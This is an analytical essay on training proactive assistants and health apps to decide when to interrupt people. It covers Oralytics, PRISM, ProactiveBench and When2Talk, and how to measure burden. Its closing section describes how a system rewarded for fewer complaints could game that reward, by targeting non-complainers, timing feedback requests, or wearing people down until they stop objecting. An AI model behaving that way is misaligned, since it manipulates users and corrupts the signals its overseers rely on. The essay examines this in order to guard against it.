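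The simulation is weak evidence that the deductions are right, because the simulated people tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds that trigger the deductions. If real people tire at 30%, the deduction comes too late, and if they never tire, it makes the system withhold useful prompts.

The deduction also probably doesn't measure felt cost at all. Trella and colleagues included it because annoyed people may stop responding to later prompts, and they judged each version by brushing alone. By that measure, someone who hated every message but kept brushing would look the same as someone who didn't mind them. The aims in the trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, also concern brushing and app use.

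Micro-randomisation could have replaced part of this guesswork. Researchers can use the trial's records to estimate how much less a prompt helps after a week with many prompts, and set the next deduction accordingly. The estimate would still measure lost brushing rather than annoyance, but it would be based on what recipients did.

### What the Oralytics trial found

Trella and colleagues examine whether the algorithm learned anything, and leave the trial's main result, whether prompts improved brushing overall, to a separate analysis. They compare the algorithm's estimates for 16 situations with 500 simulated trials in which prompts made no difference in the situation being examined.

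The algorithm had learned that prompts help in the evening for someone who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that they don't help in the morning for someone who had been brushing almost ideally, had received a prompt about 45% of the time and had opened the app. In a third situation, the estimate had risen steadily during the trial as if the algorithm were learning, but the simulations produced similar rises by chance, so a team that looked only at the rise would have believed in an effect that may not exist.

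The deductions probably played a small part. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts went out in 34% of the half-day periods for the 69 people analysed, with little variation between people. Weeks above 80% must therefore have been rare.

A more basic problem was that many prompts arrived too late. Participants had told the researchers when they usually brushed, and the app used those times throughout. (Gullapalli and colleagues describe prompts at the stated time, while the earlier papers describe them as coming an hour before.) The app sent 3,319 prompts. People brushed in 1,808 of the half-days with a prompt, but in 47.6% of those they had brushed before it arrived. Only about 950 prompts, or 29%, came before a recorded brushing, which followed 2.2 hours later on average.

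A reminder to do something you have just done is probably more irritating than one that arrives in time, but the reward formula deducts the same amount for both. The app couldn't cancel reminders for people who had already brushed, because the toothbrush uploaded its data only when it was back on its charger.

Gullapalli and colleagues now predict each person's brushing time from their recent habits and schedule the prompt earlier by a margin that grows with the prediction's uncertainty. In early results from 20 people in a second trial, 59% of the scheduled times fell within the three hours before a brushing, compared with 49% of the times people had stated. For the one hour before a brushing, the figures were 19% and 26%, though that difference was not statistically reliable. The new method does better over three hours partly because it prompts earlier, and people may forget an early prompt.

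HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, also accounts for the later effects of each prompt. According to Trella and colleagues, the algorithm Liao and colleagues designed for the app bases this adjustment only on previous prompts, whereas the Oralytics deduction also depends on how the person has been doing. HeartSteps therefore assigns the same burden to two people with the same recent prompts, even if one has been following the advice and the other ignoring it. Users don't report the burden themselves in either system.

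Other health apps wait for sensors to detect a suitable moment. Sense2Stop, for example, offers smokers support when wearable sensors indicate stress, because stress can make them more likely to smoke. The sensors help detect when someone needs help, but a stressed person may still not want their phone to buzz.

### Learning from acceptance

An assistant that comments on computer work has no direct measure of whether it helped, so Lu and colleagues, who built an assistant called Proactive Agent, used acceptance instead. They collected records of people's computer activity, along with suggestions an assistant might make and labels for which suggestions were acceptable. They used such labels to train a reward model, which scores new suggestions in place of a person. Other researchers now use their test, ProactiveBench, and its judge.

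Acceptances are attractive training data because they are plentiful and easy to record, but people decide whether to accept a suggestion only after it has interrupted them. If the suggestion will save them two minutes, it makes sense to accept it, even if the interruption took away five minutes of concentration. A system trained on acceptance counts this as a success, although the person would have been better off without the message. People also say yes to avoid the awkwardness of refusing, as Bohns found in experiments on requests.

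Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, report that silence was acceptable in about 51% of the test's events. In only 14% of all events was silence acceptable and every suggestion unacceptable. The labels therefore allow either silence or a suggestion in about 37% of events. A model that learns to speak whenever a suggestion would be accepted will speak in all of these, even though the person would have been content with silence.

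The number of needless interruptions also depends on how often the assistant checks whether to help. Proactive Agent's desktop demonstration checks every 15 seconds, or 1,920 times in an eight-hour day, so wrongly speaking up at 1% of those checks would mean about 19 needless interruptions.

### Separating need from acceptance

The method in *PRISM*, which estimates need and acceptance separately, combines the two probabilities with two costs that the developer sets, one for a false alarm and one for missing a chance to help. Offering help costs, on average,

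(1 − p_accept) × C_FA,

because a false alarm is an offer the user would not accept. Staying silent costs

p_accept × p_need × C_FN.

The assistant should offer help when the first cost is no greater than the second, which happens when

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN).

Suppose a missed opportunity to help is twice as bad as a false alarm. If the user has a 90% chance of needing help, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.36. If the chance is 20%, the threshold is 0.71. The system would make an offer with a 50% chance of acceptance in the first case but not in the second.

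This is Horvitz's break-even rule with need added. It has the same weakness as training on acceptance, since an accepted offer carries no penalty in the formula, even if it was badly timed.

It is unclear which threshold the software used. An appendix gives a different formula, p_need × C_FN / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN), as the source of all the reported results. In the example, that formula gives a threshold of 0.64 when need is 90% and 0.29 when it is 20%, so the assistant would become more reluctant as need increased. That description may apply to only one summary score. If the formula was used throughout, the results come from a rule in which need has the opposite effect to the one above.

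The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,800 examples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on ProactiveBench:

| Model | Share of offers that were false alarms | Share of chances to help that it took |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive Agent's version of Qwen2-7B | 50.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 26.7% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 22.9% | 98.9% |

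The trained model improved on the untrained one mostly by offering help when the untrained one had stayed silent. The false-alarm rate fell by less than four points.

Further comparisons support estimating need separately. When the system relied on acceptance alone, 62.5% of its offers were false alarms, compared with 29.1% when it relied on need alone. The researchers attribute the difference to people often accepting suggestions that are helpful but badly timed, which would make acceptance a poor guide by itself.

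The threshold also depends on accurate probabilities. With the untrained model, a threshold that varied with need produced more false alarms than a fixed threshold of 0.5 and took 72% of the chances to help, compared with 92% for the fixed one. After training, the researchers rescaled the probabilities to match outcomes better, which reduced the average gap between predicted and actual acceptance rates from 13.2 to 7.4 percentage points. The Brier score for acceptance barely changed, from 0.186 to 0.182. Such rescaling makes forecasts more or less extreme without changing their order, so it can't help the system tell a welcome offer from an unwelcome one.

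A majority vote of three language models, including DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied the training examples, decided which offers counted as false alarms. Seven volunteers also labelled 229 events and agreed with the vote 89% of the time. By the volunteers' labels, PRISM's false-alarm rate was 25.9% and DeepSeek-R1's was 29.7%, so PRISM's advantage doesn't seem to come only from using automated judges. But the volunteers were reading records of computer activity, not being interrupted themselves. The paper warns that automated judges may differ from real users and overlook the mental effort of an interruption when someone is absorbed in their work.

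The recipients didn't supply the penalties for a false alarm and a missed chance either. The researchers varied them to show that a developer can make the assistant more or less eager without retraining it. When they penalized a false alarm slightly more than a missed chance, instead of a quarter as much, false alarms fell from 29.6% to 23.2% of offers, and the share of chances taken fell from 100% to 89.6%. This adjustment is useful, but somebody still has to find out which setting users would want.

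### Deciding without a language model

Liu and colleagues tested whether an assistant needs a language model to decide when to act. Their alternative represents a person's activity as a network in which each event connects to the files, applications and web pages involved, and to the events before and after it. If someone edits the same script four times, all four edits connect to one point in the network. A small model reads this network and gives the probability that help is warranted now. It also picks out the files and pages that matter, and a language model writes the suggestion only if the small model decides to act. (The small model does borrow a ready-made text encoder to read the names of things.)

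The researchers measured how often each model rated an event that required help above one that didn't, where guessing would give 50%. The small model scored 73.8%, and the best of the language models they tried scored 66.8%. The small model took 11 milliseconds per decision, compared with 40 or more for the language models. It can also run on a laptop, so an assistant can decide whether to speak without sending a person's activity record off their computer, though a language model elsewhere may still receive part of the record when the assistant speaks.

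The small model was much worse at calibration. Its probabilities differed from the actual rates by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with about 60 for the language models, 29 for a plain rule and 20 for a simple statistical model. A developer could use the small model to choose the ten best moments in a day, but putting its raw probabilities into a formula like PRISM's would be a mistake.

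Adding the small model improved the suggestions of all 14 language models tested, raising a combined score for false alarms and missed chances by an average of 16.7 points. Timing accounted for little of this gain. When the language models spoke at every event but still received the list of relevant files and the same instructions, their scores were only 3.2 points lower than with the full system.

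Scores on this test are hard to compare across studies. With the original prompt and Lu and colleagues' reward model as judge, 85% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's offers were false alarms. The PRISM study used different judges, and the figure for the same model was 26.7%. An assistant trained to satisfy one set of judges could do badly with the other, and neither set consists of people the assistant interrupted.

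### Passengers who missed the interruptions

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) did ask the people interrupted. In the study, 41 people aged 19 to 30 rode in a virtual-reality simulation of a self-driving car while watching the road or using a phone. Under one policy, the car's voice announced all six events of a ride immediately. Under the other, it announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, delayed two messages by 20 seconds, and skipped the other three events. The researchers fixed both policies in advance, so neither learned from the passengers.

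| Average rating out of 7 | Announces everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the decision | 4.95 | 4.96 |

A system trained only to avoid interrupting people would learn the selective policy, even though silence can be less useful to passengers. When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, saying nothing reduced the interruption rating from 3.68 to 1.49, but it also reduced the usefulness rating from 4.71 to 2.39, and passengers considered silence no more appropriate than speech. Some wanted to know that the car had noticed, and one said that hearing about an event "confirms that the car noticed the event too".

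Delaying a message worked better than dropping it. Passengers found the two delayed messages less interrupting and more appropriate, with no reliable loss of usefulness. A system can't learn this if its training only lets it choose between speaking and staying silent.

Passengers rated the emergency-vehicle message slightly more interrupting under the selective policy (2.46 compared with 1.90), although the message and its timing were identical under both policies. The difference is small and is one of many comparisons. If it is real, a voice that rarely speaks may startle people more when it does, and a system can't learn how intrusive a message feels without accounting for how often it has spoken.

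### Whether there is an outcome to train on

The systems described so far make it possible to test An's claim that mobile health has a validated outcome to train on, while developers of open-ended assistants have no such outcome in common.

Oralytics supports this for benefit but not for burden. Seconds of brushing are a sound measure of benefit, and they let the algorithm learn when a prompt is useless. But mobile health is hardly better than other fields at measuring burden, and the team had to invent the deduction for it. A validated measure of benefit is enough to learn when to prompt only if the prompts place little burden on people.

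Lu and colleagues' acceptance model gives developers of open-ended assistants a shared reward of sorts, but the disagreement over Qwen3-8B suggests that it is far from settled. When2Talk comes closer to what An finds missing, because the people interrupted gave the ratings. Even with those ratings, a developer would have to decide how much usefulness to give up for less interruption, and passengers' overall satisfaction did not differ reliably between the policies.

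An proposes a benchmark that includes an explicit penalty for interrupting. So far, An has scored it by machine on 131.5 hours of prepared labels, to check that its measures can distinguish between policies. Only recipients can say whether the penalty matches what they feel.

### Learning from people who don't respond

A developer might train an assistant on recipients' own reports. As in the calibration test, these reports cover only the messages the assistant sent, so the developer has to correct for the moments when the assistant chose not to send one.

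Suppose an assistant has 100 quiet moments and 100 busy ones. It sends a message in 50 of the quiet moments and 10 of the busy ones, chosen at random within each group. People find 5 of the quiet-moment messages and 6 of the busy-moment messages unwelcome, so 11 of the 60 messages sent, or 18%, were unwelcome. To estimate the rate if the assistant sent a message in all 200 moments, each report from a quiet moment must count twice and each report from a busy one ten times. That gives 5 × 2 + 6 × 10 = 70 unwelcome messages out of 200, or 35%.

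Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, and *PRISM* uses it to train its estimates of acceptance. It works only if the assistant has some known chance of speaking in every kind of moment, which a micro-randomised trial provides. It also gives a few reports large weights. In the example, six complaints account for most of the estimate, so one more or one fewer would change it by five percentage points.

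Most people don't give feedback on the messages they receive. If 100 messages bring 5 thumbs up, 10 thumbs down and 85 non-responses, a developer who treats silence as consent will conclude that 10% were unwelcome. Treating silence as rejection is no better, since people may value information they don't respond to, as the nurses in the Dutch neonatal unit valued their yellow alarms.

The developer should treat the silences as unknown and could ask about a random 20 of the 85. If people disliked 6 of those 20 messages, or 30%, then about 26 of the 85 were probably unwelcome, which brings the total to about 36 in 100. Some people will ignore the question too, and they may be the most annoyed, so the developer should also report how the estimate changes if everyone who ignored it disliked the message.

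### People who leave and people who differ

People who switch an assistant off are no longer counted in its training data or its opening rates. Trella and colleagues wanted to limit the burden on users partly because, they note, health apps have high dropout rates.

Oralytics drew up a new schedule of prompts each morning, but each person's phone downloaded it only when they opened the app. Anyone who stopped opening the app kept receiving prompts from the last schedule downloaded, regardless of what the algorithm had learned since. This protected the trial against network failures, but in an ordinary product, people who had lost interest would be the last to benefit from a policy of sending fewer prompts.

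To include departures in the reward, a developer can randomly assign people different numbers of messages and compare how many leave. Suppose 1,000 people get two messages a day for a month and another 1,000 get five. In the first group 40 people switch the assistant off, and in the second 100 do. The second group received about 90,000 more messages and lost 60 more people, or one for every 1,500 extra messages. If a person who leaves loses help worth 300 points, the reward should fall by 300 / 1,500 = 0.2 points for each extra message. The figure of 300 is a judgment, but the rest comes from what recipients did. The method misses people whose annoyance stops them from enjoying the assistant but doesn't make them leave.

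Because people differ, each person needs a separate estimate, but there is rarely enough data to make one. The Oralytics team had only 140 decisions per person, so they had the algorithm learn a single policy from everyone's data. When they later simulated the trial with a separate policy for each person, average brushing quality was almost the same (69.4, compared with 69.7 for the single policy). But that comparison measured brushing, and people may differ more in how much prompts annoy them than in how well prompts work.

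A compromise is to start from the group's average and move toward the individual's record as it grows. Suppose people in general dislike 20% of messages, and the developer gives this average as much weight as ten messages. If a new user dislikes 4 of their first 5, the estimate for them is (4 + 0.2 × 10) / (5 + 10) = 40%, which is between the average and their own rate of 80%. If they go on to dislike 40 of their first 50, the estimate reaches 70%. To follow changes of mind, the system can give old reports less weight, as Oralytics does with old brushing sessions, but this also makes the estimate more sensitive to chance.

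Asking users about trust at the outset may also help. Before the rides in When2Talk, passengers rated how much they trusted self-driving cars. Those with more trust were much more favourable to the selective policy, and trust had a correlation of 0.79 with how appropriate they found that policy compared with constant announcements. A designer could offer low-trust passengers brief confirmations from the start instead of waiting for them to become uneasy. Trust did not predict how interrupting passengers found the messages, so the answers would reveal more about how much passengers want to hear than about how much the messages bother them.

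### Training people to stop objecting

A system rewarded for reducing complaints can learn to do so without becoming less intrusive. It might learn to send its worst messages to people who never complain, or to ask for feedback just after it has done something helpful. It could also keep interrupting until people give up objecting. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score.

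The same problem arises without manipulation when people get used to a system. The Oralytics team treated habituation as a loss, because a person who no longer notices prompts no longer brushes better because of them. A system trained on complaints would count that person as a success. An interruption may still harm someone who no longer notices it, as Fitz and colleagues suspected of people who had grown used to distraction.

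Part of the answer is to prevent the system from controlling the measurement. Researchers should choose whom to ask and when, and they should keep the wording of the questions the same throughout training. The developer should also fix some settings in advance, such as how easy it is to switch the assistant off, so that training can't change them.

Even an independent survey will miss people who have become resigned to the interruptions, so it needs a comparison with people who haven't. Every month, a developer could show the assistant's recent unrequested messages to new users while they do their own work. If long-standing users object to 5% of the messages and new users to 30%, the assistant may have learned what its regular users like, or they may have stopped bothering to object. Withholding the messages from a random group of regular users for a few weeks would help to tell which, because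 people who had merely put up with them should be glad to go without them.
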